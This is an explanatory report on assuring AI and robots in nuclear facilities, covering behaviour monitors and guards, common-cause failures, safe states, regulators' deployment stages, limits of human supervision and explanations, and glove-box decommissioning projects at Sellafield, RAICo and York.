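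A health monitor checks the AI's internal state for signs of uncertainty. Developers can train a model to output a confidence estimate, or use the strength of its winning output instead. They can also make small changes to the input and see whether the answer changes. For example, a computer might classify five copies of an image with slightly different brightness, and set the object aside if the labels differ.

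All these methods depend on the model they are meant to check. If the model never learned to recognise swollen batteries, it may label all five copies "scrap" with high confidence. Adelard also rules out using the scores in reliability calculations. A licensee might find that 60 of 1,000 labels with a score of 0.98 were wrong, which is 6 per cent instead of the 2 per cent implied by the score. Even the measured figure would apply only to similar waste.

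A behaviour monitor checks the AI's outputs against limits, such as a maximum speed or a zone that an arm must not enter. This is usually the most reliable kind, because conventional equipment can measure speed and position without understanding the task. The limits must leave time to act, though. An arm that moves at speed v, with a guard that takes t seconds to react and brakes that slow it at rate a, travels this far before it stops:

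vt + v²/(2a)

A robot arm moving at 0.5 metres per second, with a reaction time of 0.2 seconds and braking at 1 metre per second squared, needs 22.5 centimetres to stop. If it works in a gap 60 centimetres wide and the guard keeps this margin from both walls, the arm has only 15 centimetres to move in. Halving the speed reduces the margin to about 8 centimetres and leaves about 44 centimetres for movement. A guard that makes a robot safe can therefore also make it too slow or too confined to be useful.

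Adelard describes this problem using two regions, one where the system is safe and one where it works well. Normal operation should stay inside both. Engineers can often calculate the boundary of the safe region, but they determine the boundary of the region where the system works well through tests, and a trained model may still make isolated errors far inside that boundary.

A behaviour monitor also misses errors that break no limit. If the sorting robot places a battery in the scrap bin, its position, speed and force are all normal. Adelard's route map bases its risk ratings partly on how easily monitors or people can detect the AI's failures. If detection is easy, the risk is low for a minor effect on safety functions and medium for a significant one. Otherwise, the ratings rise to medium and high.

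Some AI outputs can be checked before they take effect. For example, a computer could simulate a robot's planned movements in the cell before the robot moves, and reject any plan that leads to a collision. The AI could then produce many bad plans for every good one without causing harm, as long as the simulation was accurate and the check caught every dangerous plan.

### A separate safety function on an inspection robot

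Even a simple guard takes considerable work to verify, as the Safe-ROS project of Benjumea and colleagues shows. Their inspection robot navigates with standard packages from the Robot Operating System (ROS), a widely used collection of robot software. The packages estimate the robot's position from lidar scans and choose its path. They use probability calculations rather than a trained model, but they can still choose an unsafe path when the scans are noisy or the position estimate is wrong.

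The safety function is a separate program that reads the same scans and finds the distance to the nearest object. If this is less than 5 centimetres, it records the belief "too close", sends a stop command and records the belief "stopped". Another program, the interceptor, sits between the navigation software and the motors. It passes on the navigation software's speed commands until it receives a stop command, then sends a speed of zero.

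The researchers began with the requirement that the robot must stop immediately when it detects an obstacle within 5 centimetres. They used a NASA tool called FRET to turn this into a logical formula:

G (too_close → F stopped)

G means "always" and F means "eventually", so the formula requires that whenever the robot is too close, it eventually stops. The model checker, AJPF, cannot handle deadlines, which is why "immediately" became "eventually". A robot that stopped an hour later would satisfy the formula. With the braking rate from the arm example and a delay of 0.1 seconds, a robot could stop within 5 centimetres only if it were moving slower than about 0.23 metres per second.

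AJPF explores every way the safety program can run, and it confirmed the property. However, the property concerns the program's beliefs, and the program records "stopped" after sending the stop command, without measuring the robot's speed. The property would therefore still hold if the brakes had failed. The test environment printed in the paper may also be too simple. It supplies the belief "stopped" at random but never supplies "too close". Unless another part of the code supplies "too close", that condition never arises and the property is true whatever the safety program does.

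The researchers modeled the interceptor in Dafny, a programming language with a built-in proof tool. Dafny proved that the model sends a speed of zero while a stop is in force and otherwise passes on each command unchanged. The real interceptor is a Python program and may not match the model exactly. According to the paper's description, the robot moves again when no more stop commands arrive, but in the model it waits for a message that cancels the stop.

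A bigger weakness is that the interceptor blocks movement only when it receives a stop command. If the safety program crashes or loses its connection, no stop command arrives and the robot keeps driving. The designers could instead make the interceptor pass on commands only while it receives a regular "clear" signal. The robot would then stop whenever that signal was interrupted, including many times when nothing was wrong.

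Benjumea and colleagues tested the robot in a simulated nuclear store and in a laboratory, on a mission to visit three inspection points and return. In the simulation, the safety function stopped the robot so often near walls and objects that the researchers changed the navigation settings to keep its paths further away. The safety function still had to intervene several times. In the laboratory, they moved cones and barrels away from their mapped positions, some of them while the robot was driving. The robot stopped every time it detected an obstacle within the limit.

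The paper does not report how many times the robot stopped, so the trials cannot support a failure probability. A claim of 1 failure in 1,000 demands would need 2,995 independent stops without a failure. The researchers call the work a proof of concept and acknowledge that a hardware cut-off could do the same job. They eventually want the safety function to do things that a cut-off cannot, such as guiding the robot back to a door through stored points. This would be more useful in a radioactive room, but the safety function would need the robot's location, and verifying it would involve far more than checking one rule about distance.

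The safety function is partly independent of the navigation software. It runs outside ROS and is written in a different programming language, so the two are unlikely to contain the same coding mistake. But the two systems share a vehicle, a computer and the lidar. The researchers did this for convenience, and say a final version should ideally have separate processors and additional sensors.

### How a shared cause can defeat a guard

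The expected rate of hazardous events depends on whether failures are independent. Suppose an AI issues 20 unsafe commands a year, and a guard fails to block 1 in 1,000 of them. If the failures are independent, the expected number of hazardous events is 20 × 0.001 = 0.02 a year, or one every 50 years.

Now suppose that in 1 per cent of cases, whatever caused the unsafe command also disables the guard. This might be a faulty lidar that both systems use, or radiation damage to both computers. With N unsafe commands a year, a share c that also defeats the guard, and a probability q that the guard fails for its own reasons, the expected number of hazardous events is:

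N[c + (1 − c)q]

For these numbers, that is 20 × (0.01 + 0.99 × 0.001), or about 0.22 a year. The operator should now expect a hazardous event every four or five years. The table shows how much different improvements would help.

| Guard's own failure probability | Unsafe commands that also defeat the guard | Hazardous events per year |
|---|---|---|
| 1 in 1,000 | None | 0.02 |
| 1 in 1,000 | 1% | 0.22 |
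| 1 in 10,000 | 1% | 0.20 |
| 1 in 1,000 | 0.1% | 0.04 |

Once 1 per cent of the unsafe commands come from a cause that also makes the guard fail, making the guard ten times more reliable hardly helps. Giving it a different sensor from the AI's may help much more. Reducing the number of unsafe commands helps in every case, so the quality of the AI still matters when there is a guard.

The AI and its guard can fail together from a shared cause even when no equipment is faulty. If the robot's map and the guard's forbidden zones both come from a drawing that omits a pipe, the AI may drive an arm into the pipe and the guard will allow it. Steam that obscures the AI's camera view may also hide an obstacle from the guard's camera. If the monitor is another trained model, both models may have learned from the same incorrect labels.

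The 1 per cent share would be hard to measure. Showing with 95 per cent confidence that it is below 1 per cent would take 299 unsafe commands without a shared failure, or about 15 years at 20 unsafe commands a year. The licensee could send unsafe commands deliberately, but this would test only whether the guard blocks them, not whether the conditions that lead the AI to issue one also make the guard fail. The licensee therefore has to base its argument mostly on the design. CNSC, ONR and NRC expect the established principles of diversity, redundancy, separation and segregation to still apply to AI, so that safety never depends on a single layer.

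The failure probability claimed for the guard also needs evidence. ONR's guidance allows a figure no lower than 1 in 1,000 for a Class 2 computer-based system, so a guard that depends on software would need a substantial safety case of its own. A mechanical stop may be easier to justify, if it can prevent the hazard.

Guards can also intervene when nothing is wrong. If the AI issues 100,000 commands a year and the guard wrongly blocks 1 in 1,000 safe ones, it will cause about 100 unnecessary stops, five for every unsafe command. These stops mostly waste time on a robot, but Adelard notes that unnecessary reactor trips could cancel out the benefit of using AI.

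### A safe state to fall back on

Adelard wants every monitor to have a recovery strategy for when it intervenes, such as by blocking a command. This usually means putting the machine in a safe state or handing control to something else. Conventional software can rarely take over, because the licensee would normally choose AI only for a job that such software cannot do. Control therefore usually passes to a person, and the machine has to remain safe until that person is ready.

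A small inspection robot on a level floor can simply stop. It may still accumulate radiation dose or block someone's way, but it will probably do no harm for several hours. But Benjumea and colleagues point out that a robot is not necessarily safe if it stops near a hazard.

Stopping a robot arm that is holding a waste drum over an open vessel does not remove the hazard. If the gripper needs power to stay closed, cutting the power will drop the drum. A gripper that stays closed without power prevents this, but the drum is still hanging over the vessel. Someone or something has to move it, and if the monitor stopped the arm because the arm's camera had failed, the arm may be unable to put the drum down safely.

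The designers could provide a pad beside the vessel and a conventional program that lowers the drum onto it along a recorded path. The guard could also check the camera, the grip and the path before the drum passes over the vessel's edge, while the arm can still put it down. Forbidding that route or covering the vessel before the arm moves would be better still. The AI would have less freedom to plan, but the arm could reach a safe state from every position.

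Reactors have a similar difficulty, since the core still produces decay heat after a trip and needs cooling. For systems that only classify things, a safe state may mean choosing which kind of error to prefer. Adelard suggests that a door lock with facial recognition could deny access when in doubt. This is sensible for keeping intruders out, but the door would need another way to open in an evacuation.

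### Four stages of deployment

The Adelard route map starts with simpler, less critical systems so that licensees and ONR can gain experience before anyone attempts harder cases. The first three stages range from AI that hardly affects safety to AI whose behaviour is difficult to bound. The last stage covers AI whose failure would significantly affect safety functions.

| Stage | Effect of AI on safety | Examples | What the safety case has to show |
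|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Little or no direct effect | Predicting maintenance, drawing attention to alarms, answering operators' questions | The AI cannot interfere with safety functions |
| 2 | Some effect, which other equipment can bound | Control within hard limits, or an AI trip with a conventional or human backup | Guards and monitors will deal with the AI's failures |
| 3 | Some effect, which is hard to bound | A fully autonomous system with a safe state | The consequences of failure are low enough to tolerate |
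| 4 | Significant effect | None given | The AI is tightly constrained and reduces risk overall |

The reactor program that adjusts power within a narrow band would probably belong in stage 2, as long as a conventional system could still trip the reactor. The sorting robot is harder to place. Monitors may not detect a battery in the scrap bin because it looks like any other object there, which suggests stage 3. If the licensee replaced the press with one that could withstand a battery fire, and the cell could contain the effects of anything else the robot might do, the same robot could move to stage 1, and changing the press may be easier than improving the model.

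In stage 3, Adelard suggests pairing a neural network with a simpler model, such as a decision tree, that can veto its decisions. People can follow the steps in a decision tree, so it should be easier to justify. But it must also be able to recognise a dangerous decision. If both models examine the same picture of a swollen battery, the simpler one may be more likely to get it wrong.

Adelard wants research on all the stages to proceed at the same time, and does not treat them as rigid levels. Its separate research timetable allows one to two years to identify the gaps, and one to five years to address the first deployments, including the first acceptance of AI for low-integrity uses. More critical systems, such as AI in control rooms, come under a long-term programme of three to ten years. In March 2026, Adelard judged that the industry was still early in the first period.

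### Where full autonomy could be justified today

Adelard's present condition for full autonomy is that every possible behaviour can be shown to be safe. Adding a monitor does little to relax this condition, because the monitor may react too late.

For a robot in a sealed cell, a licensee might meet the condition without listing every sequence, by calculating the most damage the robot could do whatever the AI decides. If the arm can lift at most 10 kilograms to a height of 2 metres, a dropped object hits the floor with up to about 200 joules. If the arm can push with no more than 500 newtons, the licensee can check that every wall and container withstands that force, including repeated blows.

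Guards and monitors do not prevent every hazardous action. The robot might still put two chemicals together that react, or pile rags against a ventilation grille. To rule this out, the licensee also has to control what enters the cell and what the robot can reach. This becomes harder as the waste becomes more varied, but varied waste is the reason for using an AI.

The route map seems slightly more permissive, since its third stage includes fully autonomous systems that can make mistakes but have a safe state. The two documents are compatible if that stage describes what licensees might justify after more research. Checking plans in simulation could also allow more uses. A conventional program can test a planned arm movement for collisions far more easily than it can tell whether an object is a battery, so it may become justifiable to let the AI plan movements before letting it decide what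 to do with the waste. The simulation would need an accurate model of the cell, including anything that has fallen over since the last scan.

Adelard gives the example of a rule that would prohibit full autonomy in safety-critical uses without effective human supervision. The supervisor would have to catch the errors that guards and monitors miss, including those that look like correct decisions.

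## Whether a human supervisor can catch the AI's errors

A person watching the waste robot on a screen might recognise a swollen battery that the model has labelled as scrap, and stop the arm before the battery reaches the press. Guards that check speed and position cannot detect this mistake. But to catch it, the person has to be looking at that moment, doubt the label and have time to act.

### In command, in the loop or on the loop

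Adelard describes three forms of human oversight. With a human in command, the AI acts only when a person asks it to, and does only the task they specify. With a human in the loop, a person mediates all the AI's decisions, or at least the key ones. With a human on the loop, the AI acts and a supervisor intervenes when necessary. The "loop" is the control engineer's cycle of measuring, deciding and acting.

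In the waste cell, an operator in command would tell the robot to put a particular object in the battery bin, and the robot would then wait. An operator in the loop would confirm the robot's proposed bin for each object. An operator on the loop would watch the robot sort continuously, with a stop button within reach.

Adelard considers human-in-the-loop the most realistic form of oversight for nuclear use. It would keep human-in-command for more critical applications, or for an introductory phase before the AI gets more autonomy. The preference for human-in-the-loop is hard to reconcile with Adelard's own "limited control" level, which is closer to a human on the loop, because an AI that needs approval for every action is only at the advice level. Limiting approval to "key" decisions would allow more autonomy, but someone would have to identify those decisions beforehand, and the sorting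 model cannot reliably flag its doubtful labels.

Adelard credits the three forms to Article 14 of the EU's AI Act, but the official text, on the European Commission's *Article 14* page, contains none of the three terms. The article requires developers of high-risk AI systems to make effective oversight possible. Supervisors must be able, as appropriate, to understand a system's limits, override its output and stop it in a safe state.

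The terms appear together in the European Commission's non-binding *Ethics guidelines for trustworthy AI*. *High-Level Expert Group on Artificial Intelligence publishes Ethics Guidelines for Trustworthy AI* (Ó Fathaigh, 2019) dates the guidelines to 8 April 2019 and attributes them to an independent group set up by the Commission.

All three terms are older than the guidelines. In *Losing Humanity* (2012), Human Rights Watch used "in the loop" for weapons that needed a person to order each attack and "on the loop" for weapons that a person could only override. *Formalising Human-in-the-Loop* (2025) cites a 2016 paper by Nothwang and colleagues when describing people who mainly supervise and intervene only when necessary. EESC (2017) is an opinion of 31 May 2017 from the European Economic and Social Committee, an EU advisory body. Its rapporteur, Catelijne Muller, wanted a "human-in-command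 approach". According to the EESC's *Artificial Intelligence*, she meant that people should also decide if, when and how to use AI. They could therefore decide not to install it, so her version is much broader than Adelard's.

### Whether there is enough time

A supervisor can prevent harm only if:

time to notice + time to diagnose + time to act < time to harm

All the times run from the moment the AI makes its error. The figures below are illustrative.

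Suppose an inspection robot turns into the wrong corridor and drives at 0.1 metres per second towards an open drain 30 metres away. It will reach the drain in 300 seconds. If the supervisor takes 20 seconds to notice, 60 to work out what is wrong and 10 to stop the robot, it will stop after 90 seconds, with three and a half minutes to spare.

Suppose an AI that controls cooling water wrongly closes a valve, and the equipment heats up by 5 degrees per second. If it was 40 degrees below its limit, it reaches the limit in 8 seconds. An operator who needs 5 seconds to notice, 20 to diagnose and 5 to act takes 30 seconds, by which time the equipment is 110 degrees over its limit. An alarm that cut the time to notice to 1 second would still leave the operator 18 seconds too late, so a conventional device has to stop the heating.

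A guard can also give the supervisor more time. If a limiter on the valve kept the temperature from rising faster than 1 degree per second, the operator would have 40 seconds to respond and need 30. This calculation should use slow responses as well as typical ones. If operators take longer than 40 seconds in 1 case in 20, they will fail at least that often, even if they notice every error. That failure rate would put them at best in the band for ONR's lowest safety class.

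Where stopping is safe, the supervisor can stop the AI first and diagnose the problem later. Adelard distinguishes the concern that "something may be wrong" from detecting an error, explaining it, controlling it and correcting it. The supervisor of the inspection robot could press stop as soon as the corridor looks unfamiliar, and find out afterwards that the map was out of date. This will cause some unnecessary stops, and if the licensee criticises supervisors for them, they will learn to wait before pressing stop.

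A supervisor who has to take over, rather than stop the machine, must diagnose the problem first. If the camera fails on an arm holding a drum over an open vessel, the operator has to know where the drum is, which movement comes next and which controls still work before moving anything. CNSC, ONR and NRC want designers to plan how control passes to a person, and when and how it returns to the AI. An operator who returns control too soon may have to start again with less time left.

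### One person watching several machines

One supervisor for each robot may cost as much as one operator for each robot, so a licensee has a reason to let one person watch several. Suppose the supervisor of the inspection robots looks at each robot's screen for 20 seconds in turn. In the worst case, a robot makes an error just after the supervisor has looked away. With n robots, it takes up to 20n seconds to come back to that screen and notice the error, and another 70 to diagnose it and stop the robot:

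20n + 70 < 300

The supervisor can therefore watch 11 robots. With 12, the worst case takes 310 seconds, and a robot could reach the drain first.

This assumes that only one robot goes wrong at a time. If the supervisor has to spend 70 seconds on another robot first, the limit is 7 robots, since 8 would take exactly 300 seconds. If all the robots go wrong together, perhaps because they share a faulty map, the supervisor stops the first three after 90, 180 and 270 seconds but reaches the fourth too late. A button that stops every robot would solve this, provided they are all somewhere they can stop safely.

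Machines can share a supervisor's attention, just as they can share a sensor or a power supply. A safety case that counts one supervisor as a separate protection for each of 11 robots would therefore leave out a common cause of failure.

### Errors that look like correct answers

Adelard calls an unwanted AI behaviour a pathology and the signs that reveal it symptoms. Some pathologies have no observable symptoms because the output is wrong but plausible. For example, a language model may leave one valve out of a well-written summary of plant records, and nothing in the remaining text would reveal the omission.

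Suppose a waste robot wrongly sends 20 batteries a year towards the press. Twelve look like batteries on the screen, and the other 8 are so corroded or dirty that they look like scrap. A supervisor who catches 90 per cent of the recognisable ones stops about 11 and misses about 9. Even with perfect attention, the supervisor would miss the 8 that look like scrap. Better training or shorter shifts cannot reduce that number, but a second sensor that detects batteries under the dirt might.

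Reactor operators are used to instruments they can check more easily than an AI. CNSC, ONR and NRC point out that operators can memorise the logic circuits behind their instruments and can usually check a suspicious reading against another instrument. A trained model has no such circuit to learn, and if the licensee chose AI because nothing else could do the job, there may be no other instrument to check it against.

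Correct behaviour can also look like an error. Adelard notes that a highly autonomous AI may begin a good plan with moves that no person would choose. For example, the robot might put a can back on the heap to support a pipe that is about to roll. A supervisor who stops every odd movement will stop some good ones, but learning to tolerate odd movements may let a dangerous one through.

### Trusting the AI too much or too little

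Suppose an operator is asked to check 200 of the model's labels a day, of which 198 are right. Checking each one properly takes two minutes, or 6 hours and 40 minutes in all. Approving them all without looking takes a few minutes and gives the right answer 99 per cent of the time. An operator who does this is still formally in the loop but no longer provides any protection, and nobody may notice for months, especially if the two wrong labels a day cause no immediate harm.

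Adelard lists several other causes of over-reliance. People may assume that the AI works equally well on every kind of input, or that it takes into account everything they can see. They may doubt their own ability at a difficult task. The AI may also become less reliable as the plant changes, while its users trust it as much as before.

Under Article 14, supervisors should remain aware of automation bias, the tendency to over-rely on AI. Awareness may help, but it does not give the operator in the example any more time. For remote biometric identification, the article generally requires at least two competent people to verify a match separately before anyone acts on it. The second check adds less if both people see the AI's answer first and are inclined to believe it.

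People can also trust an AI too little. Suppose a model examines 10,000 images of welds, 10 of which show a defect. It finds 9 of the defects and raises a false alarm on 1 per cent of the sound welds, or about 100. Only about 8 per cent of its alarms (9 of 109) are real. An inspector who has dismissed thirty false alarms in a row may well dismiss the next one, even though the model is much better than chance. Adelard adds that users may lose confidence in an AI if it makes early mistakes on cases they consider easy.

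The licensee therefore has to find out how supervisors behave in practice. It could insert known errors into their normal work, such as a recorded image of a battery misclassified as "scrap", and count how many they catch. If they caught all of 29 inserted errors, the formula for failure-free tests would support a claim that they miss fewer than 1 in 10. The inserted errors would have to resemble the model's real ones and not be recognisable as tests. This would be more convincing than a standard analysis of human reliability, which, as Adelard explains, depends on a detailed description of the system and clear criteria for success.

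### Losing the skill to take over

Suppose an operator used to drive a robot arm for 1,000 hours a year. After the licensee installs an AI, the operator takes over five times a year, for ten minutes each time. The operator takes over when the AI has failed, so those 50 minutes probably include some of the hardest driving of the year, and the operator has had almost no recent practice.

Adelard wants operators of nuclear AI to be able to do the task themselves, by hand or with conventional tools. But it notes that some organisations may want AI so they can employ less skilled, cheaper staff. A licensee that does so cannot also claim in its safety case that an expert will take over. CNSC, ONR and NRC suggest keeping a minimum level of qualification for jobs that AI assists, and training people to recognise AI failures, take control and restore the AI afterwards.

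Practice on a replica would preserve some of the skill. Two hours a week would give the operator about 100 hours a year, a tenth of the former total. The sessions should include takeovers in the middle of a job, with the arm in an awkward position, because an operator who only practises whole jobs never learns to work out what the AI was doing.

### What simulator experiments have found

Onnasch, Wickens and colleagues (2014) combined the results of 18 experiments in *Human Performance Consequences of Stages and Levels of Automation*. More automation generally improved routine performance, but people knew less about the situation and coped worse when the automation failed. These losses were most likely when automation went beyond analysing information and began to select actions. That is roughly the step from Adelard's information level to its advice level, so even an AI that only recommends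 actions may reduce its supervisor's awareness.

Gyrd Skraaning and Greg Jamieson studied automation with licensed reactor operators at Halden in Norway, where crews work through realistic scenarios in a full-scale control room simulator. In *The Absence of Degree of Automation Trade-Offs in Complex Work Settings* (2020), they report that the expected trade-off did not appear. Experienced operators who know the plant well may follow what the automation is doing in a way that volunteers with a simplified task cannot.

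In *Absence of DOA Effect but No Proper Test of the Lumberjack Effect*, Wickens, Onnasch and colleagues (2020) replied that the experiment had not properly tested the lumberjack effect. This is the idea that a higher degree of automation (DOA) leads to a worse failure, as a taller tree falls harder. An operator may appear to have good awareness while the automation works and still be unable to cope when it fails.

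The Halden work is good reason to doubt that automation always makes reactor operators less aware. It is much weaker evidence about trained models, because it studied conventional automation, which follows rules that operators can learn. To find out whether crews can supervise an AI, researchers would have to hide realistic wrong advice among a lot of good advice, and measure how many errors the crews catch and how long they take. Some of the wrong advice should produce no obvious symptom, and the study should last long enough for crews to start trusting the AI.

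### Whether explanations help people find errors

An explanation of the AI's answer might help a supervisor decide when to doubt it. A common method for images produces a heat map, which colours the areas that most affected the answer. For plant data, a program may list the measurements that most affected the answer. Other methods show similar training examples, and a language model can write reasons in ordinary sentences.

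A heat map might show that the sorting model's answer depended mostly on the rusty end of an object. A heat map could also expose a model that relied on the tray instead of the object. But a model might rely on the right part of a battery and still classify it as scrap, so the supervisor still has to judge the object. Written reasons may be worse, because a language model can produce convincing reasons that had nothing to do with its answer.

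Adelard considers an explanation appropriate only if it is correct and the operator can understand it, and finds that current "explainable" AI does not meet this standard. It wants research to define what explainability should mean in nuclear operations and to look for ways of detecting errors that do not depend on explanations.

Experiments outside the nuclear industry support some of this scepticism. In *Manipulating and Measuring Model Interpretability* (2021), Poursabzi-Sangdeh, Goldstein and colleagues asked people to predict apartment prices with help from a model. Participants who could see how the model calculated its answer were less able to detect and correct its large mistakes than those who saw only the result, apparently because they had too much information to deal with. In *Does the Whole Exceed its Parts?* (2021), Bansal, Wu and colleagues found that explanations made people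 more likely to accept an AI's recommendation whether or not it was right.

The participants were not reactor operators, and a wrong apartment price endangers nobody. Professionals with more training might use explanations better. In *Human Performance Benefits of the Automation Transparency Design Principle*, Skraaning and Jamieson (2021) report benefits from a related idea, showing control room operators what their automation is doing. That is easier to show accurately for a conventional controller than for an AI, because the controller follows the displayed rule. A licensee that wants credit for an AI's explanations should therefore test whether its own operators catch more errors with them than without.

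Independent evidence will probably help a supervisor more than the AI's explanation of its answer. A display might show the label alongside the object's weight, an X-ray image or a view from a second camera. The licensee could also have the person decide first, with an alert if the AI's answer differs. Adelard suggests this arrangement, particularly for frequent or monotonous work. It keeps the person in practice but saves no work. If the person and the AI each miss 5 batteries in 100, and their errors are independent, both will miss only 1 in 400. If 3 of the 5 are corroded batteries that neither can recognise, both will miss at least 3 in 100.

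### Safeguard or scapegoat

The argument for keeping a supervisor is that people can notice hazards nobody thought to specify. A safeguard against excessive speed won't respond to smoke, an unexpected visitor or liquid spreading under a drum, but a person may recognise any of these as a reason to stop. Article 14 treats oversight as especially important for risks that remain after a developer has met the law's other requirements. A nuclear site will have many such risks, since nobody can list all the ways an AI may fail.

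The opposing argument is that a supervisor may be there mainly to take the blame. Adelard warns that organisations often put a person in the loop as a "liability sink" and expect that person to resolve AI problems that are hard to identify or explain. In the cooling example, the operator had 8 seconds for a task that takes 30. An investigation could truthfully conclude that the operator failed to intervene, although no operator could have acted in time, and might overlook the people who chose the valve, the AI and the staffing.

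*Human Oversight of Automated Decision-Making* (2025), from the EU's data protection supervisor (EDPS), distinguishes meaningful oversight from effective oversight. Oversight is meaningful if the person's active involvement improves the system's decisions rather than being a formality. It is effective if it has a tangible effect on outcomes, for example by preventing harm. The operator who approves 200 labels without looking provides neither kind of oversight. The operator in the cooling example might be attentive, skilled and fully authorised to act, but still ineffective because the fault develops too fast.

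Giving the operator more influence can make it harder to establish who is responsible for an accident. *Formalising Human-in-the-Loop* describes an unavoidable trade-off between responsibility and explainability. If the operator only accepts or rejects a finished plan, investigators can easily see what the operator and the AI each did. If the two revise the plan together, the operator has more control over it, but investigators may be unable to tell whose mistake caused the accident.

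Adelard recommends that licensees document each person's responsibilities for specific tasks before the system goes into service. It separates a person's assigned role from moral, legal and causal responsibility. Being assigned to watch the valve does not make the supervisor of the cooling system the cause of the overheating. If the records also show how long the supervisor had to act and what was on the screen, an investigator can work out whether the supervisor could have intervened.

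The two positions are compatible if the licensee claims credit for supervision one hazard at a time, as it does for guards. It could reasonably claim that a trained supervisor will stop a slow inspection robot that is visibly off course, and support the claim with timed trials. It should claim no credit for a person who has 8 seconds to correct a cooling fault, or who has to spot a battery that looks like scrap. It may still want someone to watch in those two cases, since people sometimes notice what nobody expected, but the safety case has to hold even if that person does nothing.

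## Robots in decommissioning: what has been allowed, and on what argument

Sellafield, in the north-west of England, has about 700 old glove boxes to clear. BBC's *Robotic arms could aid nuclear 'glovebox' clean-up* reports that some are up to 60 years old and still contain contaminated pipework and valves. A sharp edge can cut through the rubber gloves and into a worker's hand. A robot arm keeps the worker's hands out of the box, but if it moves wrongly, it could still break the box open, drop something radioactive or put it in the wrong container.

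In November 2024, a team at Sellafield remotely controlled a robot arm to work on a redundant glove box that was still contaminated. The licensee would need a different safety case to let an AI control the arm instead, and British engineers have drafted part of one.

### An AI for a glove box

*Implementing autonomy in nuclear robotics; an experience-informed review of applying SACE* (Mulvana, Marsland and colleagues, 2024) describes a safety case for a glove box at RAICo, a robotics programme shared by the UK Atomic Energy Authority (UKAEA), the Nuclear Decommissioning Authority (NDA), Sellafield Ltd and the University of Manchester. The engineers had a real, modified glove box with two robot arms, for samples of low radioactivity, but the AI was hypothetical. It would find a sample with its cameras, then cut, clean and package it, adjusting to the sample's size, shape and material. RAICo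 already had image-recognition software for picking up objects in research.

The team followed a method from the University of York called SACE, which examines each decision the robot has to make and compares the actual conditions with those the robot has detected. If an arm carrying an object wrongly registers its path as clear, it carries on and hits whatever is in the way. If it wrongly registers the path as blocked, it stops unnecessarily, which wastes time but harms nobody. The team rated each outcome by severity and concentrated on those that could hurt people, through cuts, indirect exposure to radiation, or direct exposure if the whole system failed.

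In one hazardous scenario, the arm hits its support frame and breaches the containment, so the arm was required to keep a safe distance from the frame. In another, the arm grips a radioactive object with the wrong tool attached, which could damage the object or spread contamination inside the box. The arm was therefore required to have the correct tool before gripping anything.

Neither requirement needs a trained model. The frame does not move, so a conventional program could calculate the arm's distance from it using the joint angles and the size of the load. An electrical connector could identify the tool. Mulvana and colleagues took a similar view of the whole project, concluding that ordinary automation could easily replace the autonomous decisions in a significant number of cases. They warn that adding AI may make a sound system less safe.

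The draft has large gaps. SACE included no method for checking that the engineers had considered every relevant condition in the box, so they relied on peer review. Analysing every task would have taken too long, so they kept only four: moving to a destination, gripping an object, preparing to cut a sample and classifying objects. They excluded the task of passing items out of the box, which they knew was hazardous and did not think an autonomous system could feasibly do with current technology. A person would therefore still have to do one of the more dangerous parts of the job.

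When the paper appeared, the team had completed two of the method's eight stages but estimated that the project was about 40 per cent complete, because the early stages take the most work. The team had identified hazards and set some requirements, but had no evidence that a trained model would meet them. It expected the AI safety case to roughly double the time spent on safety assurance.

The paper also advises that SACE cannot be applied once the hardware has been chosen, because the analysis is supposed to shape the design. Yet this project started with an existing glove box, and according to the paper, few nuclear systems are likely to be designed from scratch. The conflict would be worse at Sellafield, where the boxes are decades old and the arm has to fit them.

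### Assuming that the AI will fail

British regulators examined a similar glove box in a regulatory sandbox, an exercise in which they and licensees work through a proposal before anyone applies to use it. ONR/Environment Agency's *Regulators’ Pioneer Fund (Department for Science, Innovation and Technology)* describes the 2023 pilot. This box would hold highly radioactive material, and the participants considered two ways of using AI. In one, a person operates the arms and the AI pushes back through the controls to prevent a collision. In the other, the AI does the whole job while a person supervises remotely.

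The participants thought nobody could quantify the AI's reliability, so they proposed that the licensee assume a failure probability of 1 wherever its failure could have significant consequences. The safety case then has to hold even if the AI makes the wrong move, and using a better model does not strengthen it.

Under that assumption, safety depends mainly on the containment. The main change the participants identified was to replace the glove box with a container that can withstand any force the arm might exert in a fault. A robot does not need rubber gloves in the wall, so a new container could be much stronger. They also discussed using a weaker arm and having a conventional system separately confirm each movement. Another suggestion was to look for side effects, such as more dust or waste than expected, which might reveal a problem the cameras had missed. The report concedes that some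 of these controls would be hard to add to existing equipment.

The participants wanted the AI's algorithms locked, with formal control over changes. A model that kept learning might conflict with guidance on two standard licence conditions, 22 (modifications) and 24 (operating instructions). Mulvana and colleagues also found some incompatibilities with the licence conditions, but traced them to guidance written for whole sites and facilities rather than for something as small as a glove box.

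### From a draft to a working robot

Researchers at York built a mock-up to study how a real learned controller might be justified. *Assuring AI in nuclear decommissioning* (Imrie and Stefanakos, 2025) describes an industrial arm with a two-finger gripper, two 3D cameras, a makeshift glass wall to confuse the cameras and 3D-printed "fuel pellets". The researchers trained the controller by reinforcement learning, in which a program tries many actions and receives a numerical reward for good results. Most of this training has to happen in simulation, so the licensee would also have to justify the simulator, including the accuracy of its physics.

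The York team analysed how each function could fail and what hazards the software might cause. It then set requirements for classifying and placing objects correctly, handling them safely, finishing the task, and keeping the box and its contents intact. The team made the demanding assumption that nobody would correct the robot by hand. It also assumed that the objects had already been disentangled, which may be the hardest part of the work in an old glove box full of pipes and cables. In June 2025, Imrie and Stefanakos were still planning to apply their assurance method more fully.

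They also held a workshop with researchers, companies and regulators. Participants broadly agreed that progress would need coordinated work across the sector, and were interested in a demonstrator that covers the whole process. Neither glove box project had reached that point, because RAICo's AI was still hypothetical, although its hardware was real, and York used its learned controller with imitation fuel.

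RAICo's *Deployments*, archived in July 2026, is the latest public description of the RAICo glove box, now called RoBox. It places the glove box in a "technology trials phase" that covers remote control and autonomous functions. It gives 2025 as the target for delivering a fully automated version to a UKAEA laboratory, but does not report its delivery. That version would handle low-activity samples using sequences rehearsed on the prototype, which makes it automation by the regulators' definition. By contrast, the AI in the draft safety case was meant to handle samples that nobody had rehearsed.

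RAICo has also worked on narrower uses of software. UKAEA's *An Object Detection Model Paves the Way for Autonomous Gloveboxes* describes a model that detects sharp objects in glove boxes, a problem set by Sellafield. A newer system uses a digital twin, a computer model kept in step with the real robot. *RAICo tests digital twin robot system for nuclear work* (Salivio, 2026) reports that this system sits between the operator and the robot and can alter commands before they reach the machine. This resembles the sandbox's option in which a person drives and software prevents collisions. The system also introduces a new hazard, since an inaccurate twin could make a correct command wrong.

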